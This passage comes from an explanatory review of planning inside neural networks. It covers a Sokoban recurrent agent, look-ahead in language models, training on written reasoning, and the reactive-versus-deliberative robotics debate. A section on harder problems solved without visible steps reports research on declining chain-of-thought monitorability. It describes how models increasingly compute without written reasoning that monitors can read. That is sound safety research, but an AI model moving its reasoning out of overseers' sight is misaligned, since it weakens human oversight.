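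Finally, the network copies the winning box pushes into the channels for the agent's movement, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. It then fills in the walk between pushes and picks the next step.

The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other DRCs they trained from different random starting points, and most of these also showed the competition between directions. Their account does not yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

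### Removing the stored plan

If the path channels hold the plan, wiping their memory should do far more damage than wiping that of the other channels. At every step, the researchers set the stored values of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board and the remaining channels. A wiped channel could still respond to its current inputs but could not retain anything from earlier steps.

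| Channels wiped | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle and last rows give the fairest comparison because both interventions remove the same number of channels, yet the middle one does about four times the damage. The network therefore relies on a plan that it keeps and improves from move to move, rather than simply reading a new one off the board each time. The damage from wiping the other channels is too large to be chance, so the labels do not perfectly separate planning from everything else.

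Directly editing path channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 88% of cases. This was slightly better than the best result with probes, probably because a probe also picks up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

### Larger levels

A planning procedure should keep working on boards larger than those in training. The DRC's recurrent layers can process a board of any size because they apply the same small kernels everywhere. Only the final stage, which turns their activations into a move, requires the original size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with a simple readout that chose the same move about 78% of the time. With no retraining, the network then solved 64 of 484 published levels that exceeded ten squares in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the usual size, although many of the larger levels are also harder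 for people. One of the larger levels needed 128 extra thinking steps.

The network could push boxes through a simple zigzag corridor on boards of up to 15×15 squares but failed at 16×16, however much time it had to compute. The later study found that it failed because activation fades as a route grows, and training on small boards had made the kernels strong enough only for short distances.

To fix this, the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the layers' memory by 1.2, and the network solved zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares. It also solved a 40×40 version of the level with the wrong turn at the junction, which it had previously solved at 20×20 but not at 30×30. (The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level, but the detailed results show that 1.2 solved it and that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop.) This is good evidence that the DRC learned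 a procedure that works at many sizes and that its range depends on how well the signal persists, since a network that had memorised small boards would gain nothing from a uniform change in strength.

### How close this comes to full internal search

The DRC partly meets each requirement of full internal search. It grows several routes at once, weakens those that hit obstacles, and lets the rest compete. Extra thinking time helps it most in levels with long solutions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it held rival plans at the same time or had any way to choose between them. They later found competing routes, which resolves much of the doubt raised by the earlier result.

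However, the network compares directions only at individual squares, and researchers have not yet found a mechanism that totals the value of one complete plan and compares it with another's. The activations behave a little like values, since targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it, but they include no penalty for each step. The network normally chooses a short route only because that route connects a box to a target sooner.

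Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. When they set the network's memory to contain all but the last two squares of each route, the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. A search that compared total lengths would have picked the shorter route both times. In the eight-payoff tree, an agent like the DRC would tend to take whichever acceptable path it completed first.

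A conventional Sokoban search also represents the whole board after each push, because moving one box can open or close a route for another. The DRC has only its map of pushes, roughly divided into sooner and later, and researchers have not found that it represents the complete board at any future step. It can still handle some conflicts between boxes, as the reassigned targets and the avoided corridor show, but the known mechanism does not fully explain how. Sometimes it fails completely, as in one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, where the agent never stops trying to put two boxes on the same target.

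The network is best described as searching for routes in parallel, with pruning and local choices, and using learned rules to handle some of the interactions between boxes. This meets the definition of search when the task is to find a route for a single box. It falls short of full internal search over the whole puzzle, but comes much closer than anything researchers have shown in a chess network.

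Sokoban and the DRC's design probably both help the network learn to plan. A push affects only nearby squares, there is no opponent, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in a feedforward Sokoban network and preliminary signs of it in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man. It is unknown whether a general-purpose network would learn a similar procedure in a less grid-like task.

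### Whether this agent is amortized at all

Guez and colleagues describe the DRC's planning as amortized, meaning that the network spreads its computation over many steps while it plays. This is nearly the opposite of doing the planning computation during training. Carrying over a plan from the last move saves computation because the plan needs only small corrections, but the network starts each new level without a plan.

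No search program labelled positions for this network, so the training claim is not literally true of it. Training mainly stored a way of finding routes, in kernels that apply to every square of every board. Nothing in these weights corresponds to the leaves of a search tree. In Amos's terms, the DRC resembles a semi-amortized solver, except that it has no separate objective to check its answers against.

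Some of the network's knowledge fits the idea of stored results. Its bias toward straight routes, its initial guesses based on the board image and its tendency to avoid trapping boxes all save work that a search from scratch would require. They also make the network fast but somewhat weaker at solving levels. On the hardest set of levels, a larger DRC from Guez and colleagues solved 80% in under 48 minutes of computing. An explicit tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took 10 hours.

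The balance may also have shifted during training. The competition between directions appeared after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps, and most of the benefit from extra thinking time had emerged by 70 million. That benefit then levelled off on hard levels, but slowly declined on medium-difficulty levels while the network kept improving. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network got better at judging when to think. It may also have learned to recognise more of these levels immediately, much as practice turns a rat's planned lever presses into habits. That would mean the network was amortizing its own planning, but nobody has yet compared its plans early and late in training to test this.

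## Evidence from language models

The DRC keeps its plan on a map of the board, so researchers knew where to look for it. A language model has no board and works with text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its policy gives a probability to each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so each new token takes one forward pass. A plan could exist in the activations of a single pass, in activations that later passes reuse, or in the text itself.

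A transformer can reuse work from earlier tokens because its attention heads read the activations at those tokens. But each layer can read only what lower layers have computed, at any token, so in an ordinary transformer with 50 layers, no chain of hidden steps can be longer than 50, however long the text is. Writing out intermediate steps allows longer chains, because each token produced at the top layer is fed back in at the bottom. With 1,000 tokens of written reasoning, a chain can pass through up to 50,000 layers.

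Chain of thought lets a model store intermediate results and do more sequential computation than a single forward pass allows. A model can also search in writing by trying one approach, finding a mistake and starting another. This doesn't show that it can search within a single pass, so researchers study planning inside the network using tasks in which the model writes no intermediate steps.

The two kinds of reasoning also overlap. *What's the Plan?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote explanations justifying it. The suggested answer must have shaped the explanations, so the models made part of the decision before the visible reasoning.

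Training differs from the chess and Sokoban cases too. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as the source of the intelligence that other training methods mostly harness. Much of the text comes from people who planned what they wrote. Someone writes "an" because "accountant" is coming, or mentions a key in chapter one because a character needs it in chapter nine. The model receives the words without the plan. The training claim therefore holds only loosely for pretraining. Planning shaped the training data, but a model might learn to predict the results through habits of phrasing, look-ahead, or both.

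### Computing ahead or leaving useful traces

Activations at one token often contain information about tokens that come much later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two reasons for this. In "pre-caching", the network computes features because they will help with later tokens, even though they do not help predict the next one. In "breadcrumbs", the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones.

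For example, a model might work out that a recipe is for soup because this helps it predict the next ingredient. The same fact helps it predict "bowl" three sentences later. A probe could then predict "bowl" from the early activations, even though the model computed nothing specifically to prepare for that word.

Ordinary training encourages both. If ℓₜ is the prediction loss at position t and hₜ stands for the activations there, the training signal that reaches hₜ is

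∂ℓₜ/∂hₜ + Σ ∂ℓₜ₊τ/∂hₜ,

where the sum runs over all later positions, τ = 1, 2, and so on. The first term adjusts the activations to predict the next token. The others adjust them to help with later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained models without those later terms, a method they call myopic training. A model trained this way can still use old activations, but it has no incentive to prepare them in advance. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model was probably pre-caching.

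"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" (Wu et al., 2024) found clear pre-caching, where a model computes information that helps only with later words, on an artificial task that rewarded preparation. On ordinary text, the results fitted the breadcrumbs explanation better, in which information computed for the next word also happens to help with later ones, although pre-caching increased with model size. For later studies, this means that a future word found in the activations counts as look-ahead only if the network uses it to choose the words in between.

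### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming verse can be used to test whether a language model plans ahead. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the second might end in "night", but the words before "night" have to lead up to it. A model that looks ahead could pick the rhyme first and write towards it, while one that doesn't could write the line word by word and search for a rhyme only at the end.

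Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They broke the network's activations into features and traced how these affected one another, as Lin and colleagues later did in chess. In one example, the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The model then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit".

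The researchers next altered the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same changes at other tokens did not have this effect.

This meets the standard better than a probe could. The activations represented a specific future word, and replacing that word changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. The chess studies lack this kind of test. Unlike the Sokoban edits, this intervention needed a change at only one point.

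The example is weaker evidence of search. The candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, which suggests the model was choosing between endings. A search would also have to generate a line leading to each word and compare the lines. The model could instead have picked an ending by its sound and meaning, then relied on its general fluency to write a line that reached it.

The detailed account also traces only one couplet in one model. In a project report on the grant website Manifund, researchers who set out to measure the effect more widely described Anthropic's evidence as a single result from a single prompt. One prompt is enough to establish that look-ahead can happen, but not to estimate how often it does.

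### How often models plan, and whether size matters

*What's the Plan?* replaces the feature analysis with steering, which is simple enough to use on many models. Across these models, steering could change the rhyme at the end of a line or the answer to a question. The mechanisms resembled those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, so the ability to write towards a chosen word is not unique to one commercial model.

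Steering adds a signal that may be stronger or cleaner than anything the network normally computes, so a model that can follow an inserted plan may still seldom form its own. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore set two conditions for what they call latent planning. First, the model must represent a future word or concept, and that representation must cause the model to produce it later. Second, the representation must shape the text in between so that the planned word fits.

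The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of planning, because a model must write "an" before it can write "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, models that succeeded had features for the planned word, and these features caused them to write "an". Planning ability rose with size. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters were less successful but already had an early form of the mechanism.

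This is look-ahead of about one word. Couplets require looking further ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found that models often identified a rhyme in advance but that even the large models seldom planned far ahead. When they steered models towards a particular word in ordinary prose, they could bring out some planning, which also increased with model size.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested whether language models encode a future rhyme and whether they use it. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. Simple probes could detect information about the future rhyme at the line break, and the signal grew stronger with model size in all three families. But in activation patching tests, only Gemma-3-27B depended on this information.

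The other models can still rhyme without a plan at the line break, because their attention heads can look back at the last word of the first line when the second line needs an ending. The readable rhyme at the line break would then be a breadcrumb. Steering can work in many models while patching finds dependence in only one, because a model can follow a rhyme steered in at the line break without normally relying on the information there. Patching at the line break could also miss a plan held elsewhere, or in several places at once, so the negative results don't rule out planning in the other models.

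The studies give stronger evidence that planning varies with model size than they do about how often models plan. All of them use tasks in which a later word obviously constrains earlier ones. Most ordinary sentences could end in many ways, so choosing an ending early may not help the model.

### Measuring the horizon and the alternatives

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the activations before an answer are related to each step of that answer, without choosing in advance which future words to look for.

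They first trained a separate network to compress large groups of activations into one of a limited number of codes. One code summarised the model's computation on everything before the answer. Another summarised its final-layer activations at a later token, when it was about to choose what to write next. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated their mutual information:

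I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

summed over all pairs of codes a and b. If the first code says nothing about the second, this is zero. If there are two equally likely later codes and the first always reveals which will follow, it is one bit. The researchers divided each result by the largest in the same experiment, so the numbers are useful for comparing steps within a task but not for comparing the amount of planning in different tasks.

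They trained small transformers, the size of GPT-3 Small, on particular tasks and then applied the method to them. Some models learned only to predict the next token, as is usual, while others also learned to predict several tokens ahead. Both kinds generated one token at a time when tested.

In the first task, the models continued sentences in an artificial language with strict grammar rules. The code for the opening was most informative about the first new token, and its mutual information with the token ten positions later was about a fifth as high. A larger model showed the same rapid decline, and training to predict several future tokens slowed the decline only slightly.

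In the second task, the model received a list of a graph's links in random order and had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Suppose the start is 1, the goal is 2, and the links include 1–11, 11–8 and 8–2. The model should write 1, 11, 8, 2. It can't choose 11 by looking only at the links from 1, because other links from 1 may not lead to 2.

Here the link to later steps did not weaken as it had in the grammar task. When the path had two nodes between start and goal, the activations before the answer contained more information about the second node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might, and as the DRC does when it extends routes from targets. When there were four nodes in between, information about the later nodes also stayed comparatively high.

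The horizon therefore depends on the task, which fits the bound claim. Models with the same design and kind of training can compute little beyond the next step when local rules are enough, yet compute several steps ahead when the first step depends on the last.

Each graph also had a second correct path and an incorrect decoy that shared no nodes with either correct path. For problems the model solved, the researchers compared how much its early activations revealed about the correct path it did not write and about the decoy.

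| Training | Short paths: information ratio | Short paths solved | Long paths: information ratio | Long paths solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several future tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio above 1 means the activations contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. On short paths, they contained six to eight times as much information about the correct path. On long paths, the advantage was much smaller, though it was larger in the model that solved more problems.

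Keeping information about two valid routes is closer to search than following one. But the researchers measured only association and did not alter the activations, so they can't say whether the unused path affected the model's choice. The network might find everything connected to the goal in parallel, which would leave traces of both routes without the network comparing them. A similar doubt applies to the horizon, because the list of links partly determines the later nodes, and a code that only summarised the list well would carry some information about them.

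In a separate test on ordinary web text, an eight-layer model's choice of the next token was most closely related to its last layers and the 16 most recent tokens. Most of the information in those tokens came from the final one, though earlier text still mattered. Predicting web text therefore looked more like the grammar task than the graphs, but the test did not measure how far ahead the model planned.

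### How training on written reasoning repeats the loop

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's written reasoning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The next round starts from the improved model. This resembles the self-play loop, with repeated attempts and a checker in place of tree search.

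Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten. With 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Training is meant to make the first attempt succeed more often. If two of the 16 attempts are right, and right attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.125. A common version of REINFORCE subtracts this average from each reward, so the tokens in each right attempt get a weight of +0.875 and those in each wrong attempt get −0.125. The model becomes more likely to begin the way the successful attempts began, and at run time it may need only one attempt.

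Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early loop of this kind in *STaR*. A model wrote reasoning for many questions, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeated the process. When the model failed, they gave it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. On common-sense questions, the trained model performed about as well as a model 30 times larger that was trained to give the answers directly.

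The training example here includes the successful line itself, unlike a chess label from Stockfish. Training therefore amortizes the choice between lines, so the model wastes fewer steps on approaches that usually fail, but it still writes out the steps of the chosen line at run time. As in Aichmüller and colleagues' sliding puzzle, the loop gets no useful signal if no attempt succeeds.

Written reasoning extends a model's computation, but the remaining steps are not reliable enough to make the model an exact search program. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested models on tasks that require tracking a changing state exactly. Across twelve models, accuracy without external tools fell to 50% between 19 and 31 steps. If each step had the same independent risk of error, an error rate of only 2.7% per step would reduce accuracy to 50% after 25 steps. According to the paper, errors grow faster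 than that as the chain gets longer. On one of the tasks, written reasoning was right 17 to 42% of the time, while reasoning combined with external tools was right 76 to 94% of the time. Training on examples with the ideal number of steps improved accuracy by less than three percentage points.

### Training the written steps away

Researchers can also remove the steps and train the network to answer without them. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, began with a model that had learned to write out its reasoning. They repeatedly deleted a few tokens of the reasoning from the training examples and trained the model further, until only the question and answer remained.

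With this method, GPT-2 Small, a network with 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out the steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four-digit numbers. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved over half of a set of school mathematics problems, also without writing any steps.

This is distillation in a literal sense. But the network can't just be running the old written steps internally, one after another, because a long calculation has more steps than the network has layers. It must do much of the work in parallel, and it also gets several passes because it writes the answer one digit at a time.

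How the intermediate steps are removed seems to matter. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained models directly on the final answers of slower procedures, such as rewriting a question before answering it. The models kept much of the benefit for several procedures, but not for chain of thought on school mathematics. Deng and colleagues' gradual deletion did better on similar problems, though the two studies used different models. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis had similar trouble teaching models to look far ahead by training only on long graph problems. In both cases, easier intermediate stages may help models learn a computation that they do not learn from final answers alone.

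### Harder problems without visible steps

By late 2026, commercial models could do much more without written working than their predecessors. The evidence comes from pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reports the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models in the test could solve this way would take an estimated 6 minutes.

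Better pretraining appears to be one reason models can solve more problems without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026) found that models solve more problems this way when the base model, the model before later training, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathered further evidence of the same strong correlation.

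Amortized planning would lead us to expect a link between prediction and reasoning without written steps, since a better predictor has learned more from the solutions in its training text. But predicting a worked solution well may also require more computation inside each forward pass. A model with lower perplexity could therefore have better reflexes, longer look-ahead or both.

Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to architecture help. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer adds internal computation by running the same layers more than once. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI used this method in part of Astra. Raschka explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a public model that runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Nanbeige's developers found that two passes gave the best balance and that more passes barely helped.

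Raschka considers looping a small change, because a model with more ordinary layers would also do more computation before each token. A fixed number of loops still means a fixed depth for each forward pass. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three or four loops for Astra, which would raise the limit on depth without removing it. In a design Raschka calls more sophisticated, a learned component determines whether each token gets one, two or more passes through the looped layers. Such a network could use more computation on harder tokens, which is one requirement of full internal search.

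A student's time includes false starts, so the rise from 6 to 40 minutes doesn't mean that a model now looks nearly seven times as far ahead. Suppose a student spends five minutes on each of seven ideas that fail and then five minutes on the one that works. A model that recognises the right idea at once has to do only the last five minutes of work, which is no more than earlier models managed. In that case, training has replaced the search among ideas, and the computation inside the pass has hardly grown. If the right idea needs a long chain of results that depend on one another, the model must either find a more parallel method or use more of its depth.

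Human solution times can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to vary the number of dependent steps in unfamiliar problems while keeping the idea equally easy to recognise, then look for the intermediate results in the activations and alter them. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis did the first part with earlier models, using star-shaped graphs. No published experiment has traced how a model such as Astra solves a problem that takes people 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, so it is unknown whether the model evaluates several approaches or goes straight to one.

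## What the evidence means for the dispute between reactive and deliberative robotics

In the 1980s, roboticists disagreed about how much an agent has to work out when it acts. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the usual design as a chain of separate systems for sensing, planning and execution. The reactive camp wanted to remove the planner, and some also wanted to remove the world model.

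### Robots without a central planner

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) objected that every part of such a chain has to exist before the robot can do anything, and that changing one part can force changes in its neighbours. He instead divided the control system into layers by task. The lowest layer only stops the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Each layer consists of small modules that exchange messages and share no memory. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running and takes over if the higher one fails to respond in time.

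One module treats each obstacle the sonar detects as the source of a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these forces to a pull in the intended direction of travel, and the robot follows the sum. Brooks notes that this gives the same direction as an earlier method that computed a whole minimum-energy path. The robot takes the first step of a good path without computing the rest, because a person found the shortcut beforehand.

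Brooks's eight levels of competence, set out in 1986, still included planning routes on a map at level 3 and making plans to change the world at level 6. He later became more hostile to planning. In *Intelligence without reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the field's standard ideas about reasoning and planning, which come from introspection, can't account for large parts of intelligence.

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) applies similar ideas to a video game. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide (Spector, *Situated Activity*). The program behaves as if it had planned, but it keeps no explicit model of the maze. It tracks a few things by their role in what it is doing, such as the bee chasing the penguin, and a simple circuit picks the next action. Agre and Chapman accept that people often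 make plans, but they think moment-to-moment improvisation is more basic.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) granted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its perception is tuned to the right features. But he argued that activities that depend on absent things, such as taking precautions against a future event or predicting what another agent will do, need internal representations. He also argued that representations make some kinds of perception, learning and control possible or much less demanding.

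### Planning first and reacting later

A middle position was available from the start. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a planner should work out a response to every situation in advance, using descriptions of what each action requires and changes. The robot then only has to recognise its situation and give the stored response. If a baby knocks over the blocks the robot is stacking, an ordinary plan fails, but a universal plan already covers the scattered blocks. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, a reply to critics, Schoppers (1989) described the stored reactions as a cache that uses more memory to save time. The reflex agent in the eight-payoff tree also uses more memory to save time.

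*An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* (Kaelbling, 1987) calls a system reactive if it responds to changes as they happen. By this definition, a robot can be reactive even if a planner produced its reactions, but not if it follows a plan without checking whether its actions are working. Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein developed ways to compile descriptions of goals and of the world into circuits that respond within a fixed time. The reasoning about goals happens during compilation.

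Other systems built up their reactions from experience. Soar, a problem-solving program by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, uses stored rules to choose what to do. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar solves that as a separate problem and saves a new rule, called a chunk, that links the answer to the features it depended on. When those features appear again, Soar can use the rule immediately. Tom Mitchell's Theo-Agent, from 1990, did this for a mobile robot. It used a stored rule when one applied and planned when none did. After planning, it worked out which features of the situation had made the plan correct and stored a rule for all situations that shared them. Its response time in routine situations fell from minutes to under a second.

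Theo-Agent is thus an early amortized planner in the literal sense. Its rules could apply to new situations, but only where the same justification held. A neural network generalises without checking any justification, so it covers more situations but also makes mistakes that Theo-Agent would avoid.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, attacked the whole approach in 1989. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions the agent can carry out at once, which excludes an instruction to stop and think. Suppose a robot has n independent yes-or-no sensors and a on-off actuators. The sensors can give 2ⁿ combinations of readings, and for each one the plan picks one of 2ᵃ combinations of actions. The number of possible plans is therefore

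(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ).

One actuator and three sensors allow 2⁸ = 256 plans, and a fourth sensor raises this to 65,536.

He then counted the circuits that could store a plan. If every gate has two inputs, a robot can have at most

16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)

different circuits with g gates, because there are 16 types of gate, and each gate input and each actuator can connect to any gate or sensor. When there are fewer circuits than plans, most plans have no circuit of that size. With one actuator, the two counts are equal at about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 20 million gates for 30. The size of a typical plan thus grows almost in step with the number of situations, which doubles with every sensor.

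Ginsberg thought chess was an especially bad case for stored responses. Moving one piece by one square can change the best move, so he saw no reason to expect a circuit of reasonable size to hold all the responses that a winning combination requires. He also doubted that anyone could list the sensible responses in advance. For example, if a baby keeps moving the blocks, a person might carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom.

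He conceded that an agent can plan in advance for all the reasonably likely situations, and that an approximate universal plan may be good enough for fast tasks such as walking or playing a video game. But he thought such a plan would be too limiting for cognitive tasks, which he suggested defining as those an agent does better with more mental effort.

### Structure, variables and memory

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the argument applies only to arbitrary functions. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, since it would need a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, and many combinations of inputs never occur. A chessboard, for example, could be described by 12 yes-or-no sensors per square, one for each kind and colour of piece, or 768 in all. These sensors are not independent, because a square cannot hold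 both a king and a pawn.

Chapman also solved one of Ginsberg's own examples, stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways. Chapman's program, Blockhead, copies any stack it is shown, and he demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its control circuit has 152 gates. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the model stack, finds another block with the same label, clears away anything on top of it, and puts it in place. It then moves its marker up one block and repeats the process, without ever representing where all the blocks are.

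The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds blocks by label on request and reads the labels directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already complained that specially designed sensors make such problems easy. Chapman answered that, apart from reading labels, the visual operations are general and plausible for human vision. Blockhead also remembers where its markers are, so the same scene can lead to different actions, which means it is not strictly a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense.

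Schoppers (1994) reports in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* that universal plans for a Blocks World with N blocks grow only in proportion to N³, while the number of states is roughly Nᴺ. Ten blocks give roughly ten billion states but a plan size proportional to 1,000. Variables keep the plans smaller because one rule about clearing "block x" applies to every block.

A set of reactive rules can be much shorter than the plan it produces. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) uses a binary counter as a planning problem. Each action switches one bit on and all lower bits off, and is allowed only when that bit is off and all lower bits are on. Counting from zero to the highest value of a 20-bit counter takes 1,048,575 actions. A reactive agent needs only 20 rules, one for each bit, because exactly one action is possible in each state until the count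 ends.

Not every planning problem has such helpful structure. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, studied universal plans that must be small, quick to consult and certain to reach the goal whenever it can be reached. They proved that planning problems in general do not have such plans unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Dropping either the size or the speed requirement makes the task easy. An enormous decision tree can give every answer quickly, while a small planner can work out each action afresh, however long that takes.

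They also show how an agent that follows correct plans can fail to reach its goal. In an example with two switches, the goal is to turn on the first, and the planner's plan is always to flip the second switch and then turn on the first. This plan works whether the second switch starts on or off, but an agent that takes one step and then asks for a new plan will flip the second switch forever. A planner that always returns the shortest plan avoids this. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network had a similar weakness in winning positions.

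### What a trained network changes

Ginsberg's count applies to learned policies too. If each of the 109 million parameters in T82, the Leela chess network, takes 16 bits, the parameters have at most 2 to the power of 1.7 billion settings. Thirty-one independent sensors with one actuator allow 2 to the power of 2.1 billion plans, so a network of this size could not represent most of them. Yet T82 plays strong chess, where a position takes 768 sensors to describe. Good play must therefore have a lot of structure, and Ginsberg was too pessimistic about how well a compact policy could play.

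The main change is that training, rather than a person, now finds and uses the structure. Chapman describes finding and using regularities as most of the work of designing a system like Pengi, and he accepts that Pengi's failure to improve with practice is a fair criticism. Networks can also reuse what they learn, much as Schoppers's variables allow reuse. The Sokoban network applies the same kernels to every square, and relational networks apply the same parameters to every object.

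In 2023 Kaelbling returned to compiling planners, working with Mao and others. They analysed six standard planning problems with simple goals. In five of them, including Blocks World and Logistics, the number of earlier results that a backward search has to protect stays fixed however many objects there are. The exception is Sokoban, where boxes take up free space that other boxes need. These results support Schoppers on problems like Blocks World and Ginsberg on problems like Sokoban.

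Networks also don't guarantee that the goal will be reached. Jonsson and colleagues' result implies that a feedforward network, being compact and quick, can't be complete for planning problems of every size. Training concentrates on likely situations, for which Ginsberg accepted that advance planning is practical. The ring attack on KataGo succeeded because it led the system into positions that training had not prepared it for. Chess networks lose hundreds of rating points without search, which fits Ginsberg's warning that an agent that can't replan must accept permanent limits.

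### Brooks's layers and a network's layers

The layers in Brooks's robots are very different from the layers in a neural network. Brooks built and debugged each layer by hand and never altered it after adding the next. His lowest layer is a complete control system that can keep a robot safe by itself. A transformer's layers all train together, and each one works on activations from the earlier layers. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's early layers alone play far worse than the full network.

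In some chess puzzles, Leela's last layers override a winning move that earlier layers ranked highest. This is only a little like a higher layer suppressing a lower one in Brooks's design, because nobody assigned Leela's layers separate tasks, and the earlier layers are not a tested system that can take over when the later ones fail.

Evidence about one kind of system therefore can't settle claims about the other. Strong play by a trained network does not show that engineers could reach the same level by adding hand-built behaviours one at a time. Look-ahead inside Leela also does not suggest that Brooks's robots do hidden planning, since Brooks specified each module and can inspect what it computes.

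### Four readings of amortized planning

The evidence can be read as a victory for the reactive side. Searchless chess networks pick moves without running a planning program, and they play well at a game Ginsberg used as an example of what reactive systems could not do. Aichmüller and colleagues' network solved huge Blocksworld problems without search, and most of the agents that Hamrick and colleagues tested performed nearly as well when they acted without it. *Methods for deciding what to do next and learning* distinguishes classical planners, which have explicit goals, from reactive ones, which have implicit goals. The learned systems fit the reactive description too, since a chess network, for example, pursues checkmate although its input doesn't mention it.

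The problem with this reading is that planning may happen even when no planning program runs. Ginsberg noticed this possibility in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's design. Its action circuit was simple, but its perception component could transform the sensor readings in any way, so it might do the planning itself before passing on a signal such as "take action 1 now". A neural network has no fixed boundary between perception and action. The Sokoban network looks from outside as if it responds directly to the board, but internally it builds and prunes routes, and its choice of action depends on the stored plan. This is hard to reconcile with Brooks's 1991 position.

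The deliberative side can argue the opposite. Search produced the training data for Leela and for the networks that learned from Stockfish, so planning contributed much of their skill before their first game. Networks can also represent things that are absent, which Kirsh said some tasks require. Leela's activations contain information about where a rook will land two moves later, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before it began the line. Adding search back makes chess networks much stronger, which suggests that explicit planning still provides something the networks lack.

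But a policy isn't a planner just because a planner helped produce it. A printed table of logarithms took a lot of calculation to make, but its reader only looks up values. The argument from training also fails for the Sokoban network, which learned without any search program. Even Kirsh's point needs care, since a reflex can deal with an absent event by responding to a present sign of it. An animal that stores food when the days get shorter is prepared for winter whether or not it represents winter. Where researchers have found future steps through interventions, they have found much less than the classical design required. They have not found a complete future board in the Sokoban network, and its goal is built into its parameters, so no one can simply give it a new goal.

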